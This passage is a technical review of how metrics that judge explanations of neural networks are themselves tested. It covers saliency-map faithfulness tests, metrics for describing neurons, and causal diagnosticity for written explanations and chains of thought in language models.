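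They compared four metrics that remove the most important pixels and measure the loss of accuracy. Fidelity removes all the selected pixels. ROAR retrains the network, as described above. R-Fidelity removes only a random half of the selected pixels. F-Fidelity, which they propose, does the same but never removes more than a tenth of the image. It also uses a copy of the network fine-tuned on images with random pixels missing.

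The table shows the rank correlation between the noise level and the metric's score for a ResNet. The correct value is −1, because removing pixels chosen by a noisier map should do less harm. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively, and LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM.

| Metric | SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
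|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −0.68 | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.26 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards. F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every column, but Zheng and colleagues are too generous in saying that it keeps its superior performance with LayerCAM. Its correlation there was −0.26, which is better than the other three metrics' results but still poor. Even −0.60 is weak evidence, because a random order of six maps does at least as well about one time in eight.

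Fidelity's failure probably has to do with the network's sensitivity to missing pixels. Blanking a random tenth of the pixels lowered the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73 to 42 per cent. A Grad-CAM map selects compact regions, and adding noise scatters the selection over the image, so removing the pixels selected by a noisier map can lower accuracy more, even though the map is not a better explanation. After the extra training, the same loss of pixels hardly affected accuracy. Results on text support this account. An LSTM, an older type of language network, lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy when a tenth of its input was missing, and plain Fidelity ordered its explanations perfectly.

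When Zheng and colleagues instead removed the least important pixels first, all four metrics ordered the image maps correctly. This seems to confirm that the undamaged maps were good, but the result could also be due to how scattered the remaining pixels were. Keeping one compact region, even a badly chosen one, leaves a recognisable piece of the photograph, whereas keeping the same number of scattered pixels may not.

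Zheng and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using coloured digits that filled between 10 and 25 per cent of the image. If a map ranks the digit's pixels first, F-Fidelity's score should rise until the selection is as large as the digit, and should eventually fall as background pixels dilute the selection. With the standard settings, the fall should begin at 25 per cent of the image for the largest digits and by 20 per cent for the smallest. The measured curves followed these predictions, though they bent gradually instead of turning sharply. The test checks what size of explanation the metric favours, and it assumes that the network relies about equally on all of the digit's pixels.

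Separate heads would allow a stricter version of the noise test. The tester would start with compact patches on the connected photograph and move them, one by one, to the disconnected ones. Each move replaces selected pixels that could affect the output with pixels that can't, while keeping the patches equally compact. A metric that removes the selected pixels should then show a smaller average drop after each move, reaching exactly 0 when no patches remain on the connected photograph.

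## Testing metrics for descriptions of neurons

Saliency maps explain a single output. Other explanations use words to describe one part of a network, often a neuron. A neuron is a unit that returns a number, called its activation, for every input. If a neuron in an image classifier has high activations for photographs of dogs and low ones for everything else, "dogs" is a good description. A tester can also damage this kind of explanation, by making the description too narrow ("poodles") or too broad ("animals"), and a sound metric should give both a lower score.

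*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this idea into two tests and ran them on 18 metrics. Each metric compares a list of the neuron's activations on the inputs in a dataset with a list of concept labels, which record whether each input fits the description. The labels can come from the dataset, from people or from another model. Many metrics also need yes-or-no activations, so the tester counts the neuron as active on, say, the 5 per cent of inputs with the highest activations. The same comparison works for any unit that returns one number per input, including a latent of a sparse autoencoder.

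### A neuron that responds to pets

Suppose a dataset has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three and inactive on the rest, so the correct description is "pet". Three of the metrics are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active and concept present}}{\text{active}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active and concept present}}{\text{concept present}}$$

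$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{active and concept present}}{\text{active or concept present}}$$

where each term is a number of inputs and IoU stands for intersection over union. The scores are:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does so for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct description.

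These definitions treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats the concept as the truth, which swaps the names precision and recall, so the formulas are worth checking before comparing papers. Precision here is also a different quantity from the Focus score of the earlier sections.

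The most common human evaluation measures only recall. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. People don't see the other inputs, so they can't notice if many of those also fit the description without activating the neuron.

### Deleting and adding labels

The two tests don't require a list of narrower and broader concepts, because they damage the concept labels at random. The missing labels test imitates a description that is too narrow:

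1. Score the neuron with the labels of its correct description.
2. Go through the positive labels and delete each one with a probability of one half.
3. Score the neuron again and record the change.

The extra labels test imitates a description that is too broad. The tester keeps all the positive labels and adds about as many false ones, on randomly chosen inputs that don't contain the concept. The other steps are the same.

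Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1. They then calculate the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90 per cent in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

The real neurons come from eight settings. Six use image models, with labels for objects, scenes or features of birds. The other two use versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in which each tested neuron predicts one particular token. The table gives the average percentage of real neurons for which the score fell.

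| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear relation between activations and labels | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists, as vectors | 99.5 | 99.3 | Yes |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| IoU | Overlap of activity and concept | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
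| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the two lists swapped | 99.2 | 95.6 | Unclear |
| WPMI | Weighted mutual information | 95.9 | 58.8 | Unclear |
| Recall | Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean accuracy on active and inactive inputs | 98.7 | 53.7 | No |
| AUC | How well labels separate active from inactive inputs | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a biased sample | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |
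| Rank correlation, top-and-random | The same, using ranks | 80.0 | 59.8 | No |
| Precision | Share of concept inputs that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Inverse AUC | How well activations separate inputs with and without the concept | 52.8 | 100.0 | No |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation with the concept minus without | 59.8 | 99.3 | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean accuracy on inputs with and without the concept | 64.2 | 99.5 | No |
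| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which activity and label agree | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |
| Rank correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1 | 49.2 | No |

A figure near 50 per cent can simply mean that the score moves up or down by chance. Deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average, but on a real neuron each deletion shifts it a little, and about half of the shifts are downward. On the simulated neurons, precision stays at exactly 1, so the share of downward shifts is 0 per cent.

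F1 and IoU did worse than their averages on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, where deleting labels lowered the scores for only 57 per cent of neurons. The activity threshold may be the cause. If it is so strict that a neuron counts as active on only four of the 100 photographs that contain the concept, and on no others, F1 is 8/104, or 0.077. Deleting half of the labels among both the active and the inactive photographs lowers F1 only slightly, to 4/54, or 0.074. But if three of the 50 remaining labels happen to be on active photographs, F1 rises to 0.111. Recall fell for 96 per cent of neurons in this setting, which fits the explanation. It can't fall if all four active photographs keep their labels, and the probability of that is 1 in 16. The test made only one random deletion per neuron, and averaging over several would have reduced this effect.

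The test also favours F1 and IoU on hidden layers. Nobody knows the correct descriptions there, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU. That IoU has little room to rise, so random damage will almost certainly lower it. This doesn't affect the conclusions about the metrics that failed.

### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

When a neuron is active on exactly the inputs that contain its concept, accuracy starts at 1. If those inputs make up a share $f$ of the dataset, deleting half of the positive labels lowers accuracy by $f/2$, because each deleted label creates a mismatch. The fall does not exceed the threshold of 0.001 when $f$ is 0.2 per cent or less. A single ImageNet class covers 0.1 per cent of the photographs, so deleting half of its labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005.

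IoU behaves differently because it ignores the inputs with neither activity nor concept. After the deletion, activity and concept overlap on $f/2$ of the inputs, and one or the other is present on $f$, so IoU is 0.5 however rare the concept is. The falls for this ideal neuron are:

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | As many false labels added |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
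| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | $f/(2(1-f))$ |
| Accuracy | $f/2$ | $f$ |

The real neurons follow the same pattern. Deleting labels did not lower accuracy by more than the threshold for any neuron in the object and scene settings, but it did for 87 and 100 per cent of neurons in the two bird settings, where every concept is present in at least 5 per cent of the photographs. The models are old, but the falls in the table follow from the formulas and would be the same for newer models.

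Lowering the threshold would help with only some rare concepts. At 0.0001, accuracy would still miss the deletion for concepts present in 0.02 per cent of inputs or fewer, and the latents of sparse autoencoders can be that rare. Without noise, even a tiny difference in accuracy would rank the correct description first, so the failure matters most when the labels contain errors or the dataset is small.

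Top-and-random sampling fails for a related reason. Researchers who score neurons of language models often save money by labelling only a few inputs, half of them from those with the highest activations and half chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. False labels on a share of about $f$ of all inputs can lower the score only if at least one of them is in the sample. For the 25 random inputs, the probability of this is

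$$1-(1-f)^{25}$$

or 92.8, 22.2 and 2.5 per cent for concepts on 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of inputs. In the simulation, the correlation fell in 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 per cent of cases. Correlation itself is sound, but this sample makes it almost blind to descriptions that are too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. Those scores were correlations calculated on top-and-random samples, which combine the texts that activate a neuron most with random texts. This sampling may explain why descriptions with high scores still failed the test.

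### Real categories instead of random labels

Adding false labels at random only imperfectly imitates a description that is too broad. If a dog neuron were described as "animal", the false labels would fall on cats and bears, which may activate the neuron slightly, rather than on random photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra labels test on 1,000 ImageNet output neurons, using the smallest category above each class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For the missing labels test, they used 400 units that represent broader categories and replaced each category with its largest subcategory.

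They call the results essentially identical to those with random labels. This is true of the verdicts, since the five passing metrics scored between 91 and 100 per cent and recall again scored 0 on the extra labels test. But the share for balanced accuracy rose from 0 to 65 per cent, and the share for AUC rose from 17 to 52 per cent.

The size of the real categories probably explains much of this. Doubling the labels of one ImageNet class lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005. A category with four classes adds three false labels for every correct one and lowers it by 0.0015, which is above the threshold. So random doubling is a harder test for these metrics than many real mistakes.

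### Neurons whose function is known

A second experiment compares correct descriptions with wrong ones. In the output layer of a classifier, each neuron has a known function, such as detecting tabby cats. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 class names, there are a million neuron-description pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A good metric should score the correct pairs above all the others. Oikarinen and colleagues graded each metric by AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

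The first column below is the average over ten settings. (The caption of the published table mentions eight, but the averages match the ten sets of detailed results.) The other two columns come from one vision transformer, first with only the ImageNet classes and then with 400 broader categories added as both neurons and descriptions.

| Metric | Average | Classes only | With broader categories |
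|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 0.999 | 0.786 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |

F1 and IoU share a row because F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so they always rank descriptions in the same order.

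Precision nearly matches F1 here, even though precision failed the missing labels test. In most settings, the wrong descriptions are other classes, and a tabby neuron is rarely active on sports cars, so "sports car" gets a low precision. Precision fails only when a candidate description is a narrower version of the correct one, and lists of separate classes contain no such candidates. When the candidates are only classes, every metric in the table scores at least 0.997, so we can't use this setting to tell good metrics from bad ones.

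Adding broader categories introduces the mistakes that the label tests imitate. Recall then performs much worse because "dog" and "animal" both get a perfect score on a neuron for one breed. The mean activation difference also performs much worse, probably because "poodle" gets a nearly perfect score on a dog neuron.

Precision has the same bias towards narrow descriptions but still scores 0.859, possibly because of the activity threshold. If only the top 0.1 per cent of photographs count as active, a dog neuron is active on about as many photographs as ImageNet has of a single breed. The active photographs are likely to show many breeds, so they include only a few poodles, and "poodle" gets a low precision. With a different threshold, the bias could lower precision's score.

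The two experiments therefore suggest that someone could use precision to pick the right class from a list of unrelated ones, but should not use it to choose between "cat" and "black cat". Descriptions written by a language model often differ in this way.

Known neurons are also an imperfect reference. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden neurons, which researchers usually want to explain. A neuron can also detect its assigned concept poorly. In one setting, which used simple detectors for bird features trained on top of CLIP, even the best metric, correlation, scored only 0.468. If a detector for a certain wing colour mostly responds to something else, a low score for the official description is correct.

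### A passing metric that depends on average activation

Cosine similarity passed both label tests and came second on the known neurons, but it has a fault that neither experiment exposed. Adding the same amount to all of a neuron's activations can change which description scores highest. The pets neuron has activations of 1 for the pets and 0 for the other animals, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.71. Adding 1 to every activation changes the scores to 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal", which makes the wrong description score higher.

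Such a shift doesn't matter to the network, because the next layer can cancel it with its own constant terms. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of 112 neurons trained to detect features of birds, and repeated the ranking experiment. The result for cosine similarity fell from 0.899 to 0.044, while the results for all the other metrics stayed the same. (Their text gives different figures, 99.07 and 0.93 per cent, but both pairs show a large drop.) A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so they recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

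### CoSy's validation with true and random descriptions

Some metrics generate images from the description, so they don't need a labelled dataset. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the description to a text-to-image model and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

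Their validation is an expected-score test with two extremes, the true class name and a randomly chosen one. They scored both for 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet models.

| Model | AUC, true | AUC, random | Difference, true | Difference, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
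| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

As expected, the true names scored near the maximum AUC of 1 and the random names near the chance level of 0.5. Scores for individual random names varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a single AUC of 0.7 is weak evidence for a description. The test also depends on the networks responding to generated images as they do to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this for the same models and found slightly higher activations for the generated images, but with a large overlap.

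These two scores correspond to the inverse AUC and the mean activation difference in the label tests, and both failed the missing labels test. The results are compatible because a random class name is almost always entirely wrong. CoSy's validation contains no description that is half right, such as "poodle" for a dog neuron. Generated poodles would activate that neuron about as strongly as generated dogs in general. The dogs among the control photographs would hardly lower the AUC, by at most 0.01 if they make up 1 per cent of the control set.

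Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a metric for generated images must tolerate some missing labels, because nobody has checked which control photographs contain the concept and the comparison treats them all as negative. A stricter metric would give a correct description a lower score whenever control photographs contained the concept, so they suggest combining a tolerant metric with one that detects descriptions that are too narrow. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both label tests on simulated neurons at every frequency tried. On the hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, it scored 89 per cent with missing labels, just below the pass mark.

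*LINE* (2026), which introduces a method for describing neurons in image models, still uses both of CoSy's scores as a benchmark. *Circuit Insights* (2025) instead combines several scores, including purity, which measures whether a unit responds only to the described concept, and faithfulness, which measures the unit's influence on the model's output. None of the 18 metrics measures that influence, because they only compare activations with inputs.

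### The cost of a better metric

Recall is popular partly because it is cheap to measure. People need to label only the inputs that activate the neuron most, whereas correlation needs labels for the whole dataset. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling the whole dataset would cost about 600 dollars for a single neuron and description, with three people labelling each input.

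Mistakes by the people labelling the inputs are a further problem, because they made errors on about 13 per cent of labels. Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs contain the concept. One person would then correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect. If 1 per cent of photographs contain the concept and two people out of three say that a photograph does, the probability that they are right is only about 6 per cent:

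$$\frac{0.87^2 \cdot 0.13 \cdot 0.01}{0.87^2 \cdot 0.13 \cdot 0.01 + 0.13^2 \cdot 0.87 \cdot 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

The study therefore uses such probabilities as labels instead of votes, which cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about five. Choosing mostly inputs on which the neuron is active and in which a cheap image model detects the concept cuts it by another factor of about 30. Unlike top-and-random sampling, this method weights each input to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. Together, these changes reduced the estimated cost of the study's comparison of description methods from $108,000 to $720.

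A small sample can also make a poor metric look dependable. Yan and colleagues simulated how far several metrics stray from their true values as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy settled fastest, both for an ordinary concept and for one present in 0.1 per cent of inputs. It is therefore the most reliable metric in their comparison, although it fails both label tests. The guaranteed margin of error for the AUC that CoSy uses is wider than that for accuracy by a factor of

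$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs with the concept. For a concept on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the factor is about 32, so the same guarantee requires about 1,000 times as many inputs.

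## Testing metrics for explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its output in writing, either after giving its answer (a post-hoc explanation) or by reasoning step by step beforehand (a chain of thought). Either text can sound convincing and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so there are faithfulness metrics for written explanations too.

Testing these metrics requires an explanation that is known to be unfaithful. Random importance values work for a saliency map, but random words don't work for a written explanation, because a metric could give gibberish a low score without using any information about the model. So the false explanation has to be as fluent and relevant as the true one.

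### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced a way to grade metrics on pairs of explanations. The diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the probability that it prefers the more faithful explanation of a pair:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has 0.5.

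Nobody can be certain which of two real explanations is more faithful. Chan and colleagues therefore require only that the assumed order be correct with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and prove that the possible errors change the result by less than $\varepsilon$. They pair word importances from an established explanation method with random ones, which they assume are less faithful. Of six metrics, the best were comprehensiveness, which removes the most important words and measures the drop in the predicted class's probability, and sufficiency, which keeps only those words. Some of this success may come from the test's design, because one of the explanation methods rates each word by the drop in probability when that word is removed, which is close to how comprehensiveness works.

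### Two versions of the same model

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) extended diagnosticity to written explanations. They call their version causal diagnosticity because they control the reason for the model's answer by changing what the model knows. The test has three steps.

1. The tester edits two copies of a model to hold different false facts. One copy learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other learns that it is London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer "No".
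2. The tester prepares an explanation for each copy. Both begin with "No", but one names Berlin as the capital and the other names London. Each is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other.
3. The metric scores both explanations on one of the copies, and the tester records which gets the higher score.

If $\bar{M}$ is the copy used for scoring, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ its own explanation for question $i$, $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ the other copy's explanation, and $Z$ the set of pairs, then

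$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the scores are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take ten pairs with invented scores:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0 |
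| Unfaithful explanation | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The points add up to 7, so diagnosticity is 0.7. If ties earned nothing, it would be 0.6. The difference is much larger for a metric that gives only yes-or-no scores. If such a metric counts every score above 0.45 as a yes, it scores the faithful explanation higher in pairs 1, 6 and 7 and ties on the other seven. Its diagnosticity is then 0.65 if ties earn half a point and 0.3 if they earn nothing.

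The design also guards against metrics that ignore the model. For example, a metric that always prefers the shorter explanation would be right on one copy and wrong on the other, so it would score exactly 0.5 when every pair is tested on both copies.

### Tasks, edits and metrics

The test uses four kinds of question. The examples below come from the paper.

| Task | Question | One copy's facts | The other copy's facts | Answer of both |
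|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher | Rihanna is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to…? | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | France |
| Object Counting | How many are fruit: apple, dog, grape? | The apple is a fruit, the dog an animal | The dog is a fruit, the apple an animal | 2 |
| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 4 | Baldwin has 3 | No |

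Zaman and Srivastava mostly used in-context editing, which puts the new facts in the prompt with an instruction to use them, without changing the model's weights. They also tried MEMIT, which changes weights in the layers that store facts. MEMIT works only with facts in a fixed subject-relation-object form, so they left it out of the multi-hop task. They prepared the explanations separately instead of generating them with the edited models, because the generated explanations might have left out the edited fact.

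They tested six metrics on two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the metrics alter the chain of thought and record how far the probability of the model's answer drops:

- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the text.
- Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots.
- Adding Mistakes replaces one word with its opposite.
- Paraphrasing rewords the text. Here a faithful explanation should leave the answer unchanged, so the score is one minus the drop.

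In one FactCheck case, the prompt stated that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling. With the full explanation, the model gave "No, he doesn't play baseball" a probability of 0.96. After Early Answering cut the explanation off mid-word, the probability fell to 0.05, so the score was 0.91.

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. It works on post-hoc explanations and chains of thought.

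### The scores

Each cell gives the diagnosticity on Gemma, then on Qwen.

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| Early Answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
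| Filler Tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Its weaker results may be partly due to the long rows of dots, which are as unnatural for a language model as blanked-out pixels are for an image classifier. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single group of three dots, the score rose from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen on FactCheck and from 0.585 to 0.765 for Gemma on the multi-hop task. Using stars or dashes instead of dots made little difference.

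The metrics didn't consistently improve with model size. On instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on Object Counting, but 0.934, 0.358 and 0.218 on Analogy.

### Two scoring rules that changed the verdict

In the first version of their paper (February 2025), Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics they tested often failed to beat random scoring. Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.280 on FactCheck with Gemma in that version and 0.893 in the published version.

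The first version counted ties as misses, which explains why Simulatability's score on FactCheck with Qwen rose from 0.013 to 0.501. If the only change was to count each tie as half a hit, the increase of 0.488 is half the share of tied pairs, so about 98 per cent of pairs were ties. Simulatability's score of 0.5 therefore means that it almost never distinguished the two explanations.

Ties can't fully explain the change for Filler Tokens. Even if every pair it missed had been a tie, splitting ties would have raised its result from 0.280 to only 0.64. The other known change is that the published version counts only a drop in probability as evidence of faithfulness, a choice that has a significant impact according to a footnote. The first version used the absolute size of the change in probability, so an explanation also got a high score if removing it made the model more confident. An unfaithful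 explanation that contradicts the edited fact could easily have this effect.

On Object Counting with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the results almost reversed. Filler Tokens rose from 0.084 to 0.903, and Paraphrasing fell from 0.936 to 0.137. The published rule makes more sense for Filler Tokens, because an explanation whose removal strengthens the answer was not supporting it. The choice is less obvious for Paraphrasing, because its score is now highest when rewording the explanation makes the model more confident, although the metric is based on the idea that rewording should change nothing.

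### When an edit is weak

If an edit fails, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edits worked using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. An edited model should have lower perplexity on its own explanation than on the other copy's. With in-context editing, this was true for nearly all FactCheck pairs, fewer pairs on the multi-hop and counting tasks, and less than half of the Analogy pairs. They suspect that the false capitals conflicted with well-known facts and advise against relying on the Analogy results.

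A failed edit causes a bigger problem on Analogy than on FactCheck. If the model still treats Rihanna as a singer, both FactCheck explanations are wrong, and a sound metric should prefer each about equally often. On Analogy, the edit is meant to remove the fact that Paris is the capital from the tested copy of the model, so that the copy relies only on Paris being a city in France. If the copy still relies on Paris being the capital, the explanation labelled unfaithful is the faithful one.

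Suppose a metric has a diagnosticity of 0.9 when the edits work, and a share $\delta$ of them fail. The metric's expected score is then $0.9(1-\delta) + 0.5\delta$ if failure makes both explanations wrong, and $0.9(1-\delta) + 0.1\delta$ if failure reverses the labels. These formulas are not from the paper.

| Share of failed edits | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
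| Labels reversed | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A score of 0.3 on Analogy could thus come from a good metric, and a score of 0.9 from a bad one.

Analogy has another weakness, because one explanation fits both copies. Paris is a city in France whether or not it is the capital, so the tester can use only the copy with the false capital. The faithful explanation therefore always uses "is a city in" and the unfaithful one always uses "capital of". A metric that favours one wording will score far from 0.5 for that reason alone. This may be why CC-SHAP scored 0.318 with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma.

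On the multi-hop task, most of each explanation applies to both copies. The two Baldwin explanations differ only in whether he has three or four children, and both correctly state that Eastwood has seven. Their scores may therefore differ only slightly, even under a sound metric.

### Does the answer depend on the edited fact?

An edit can change a fact stored in a model without affecting the model's answer. FactCheck partly rules this out, since an unedited model that has stored the fact that Rihanna is a singer would answer "Yes", and the edited copies should answer "No". On the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit, so a correct answer doesn't show that the new fact affected it.

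The perplexity check can't settle this either. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation repeats words from the prompt, so it has low perplexity even if the model ignores the fact when it answers.

One of the published multi-hop examples asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether *The Hunger Games* was the novelist P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The prompt gives 1978 as the year he died and 2008 as the year the book came out. The explanation is a correct argument that it couldn't have been his favourite, but the model preferred "yes", with a probability of 0.59. An argument for "no" can't be the reason for a "yes", so this pair has no faithful explanation to prefer.

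A tester could filter out such cases by requiring the model to give the intended answer. A stricter check would add a third edit that should change the answer. If the model still answers that Baldwin has fewer children than Eastwood after an edit that gives Baldwin nine, it isn't using the edited number.

In-context editing puts the edited fact in the prompt, so the unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt. A simple program that checked whether the two agreed would score close to 1 on FactCheck without running the model. A high diagnosticity may therefore show only that a metric detects contradictions with the prompt.

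Editing the weights removes this shortcut. The table compares the scores of Filler Tokens on Qwen with three set-ups:

| Edit and explanation | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, prepared explanations | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| In the weights, prepared explanations | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| In the prompt, the model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

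The fall in Filler Tokens' performance on FactCheck could be due to poor edits, since MEMIT's edits did much worse there on the perplexity check. But on Object Counting, MEMIT's edits did better on that check than in-context edits, and Filler Tokens still fell to chance level. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method doesn't substantially affect the overall results, because the differences outside FactCheck were not statistically significant, but this seems too optimistic for Filler Tokens, their best metric.

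The third row is also a concern, because people want to use these metrics on explanations that models write themselves. Filler Tokens' mean score falls from 0.675 to 0.504, while Paraphrasing's rises from 0.49 to 0.58, making it the best metric in this set-up. The models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact on Analogy and Object Counting, so some pairs may not really differ in faithfulness. The paper reports no such problem on FactCheck or the multi-hop task.

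The method is also limited to metrics that can score a supplied explanation. It can't use prepared pairs to test a metric that changes the question and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions the change.

### Expert labels and planted hints

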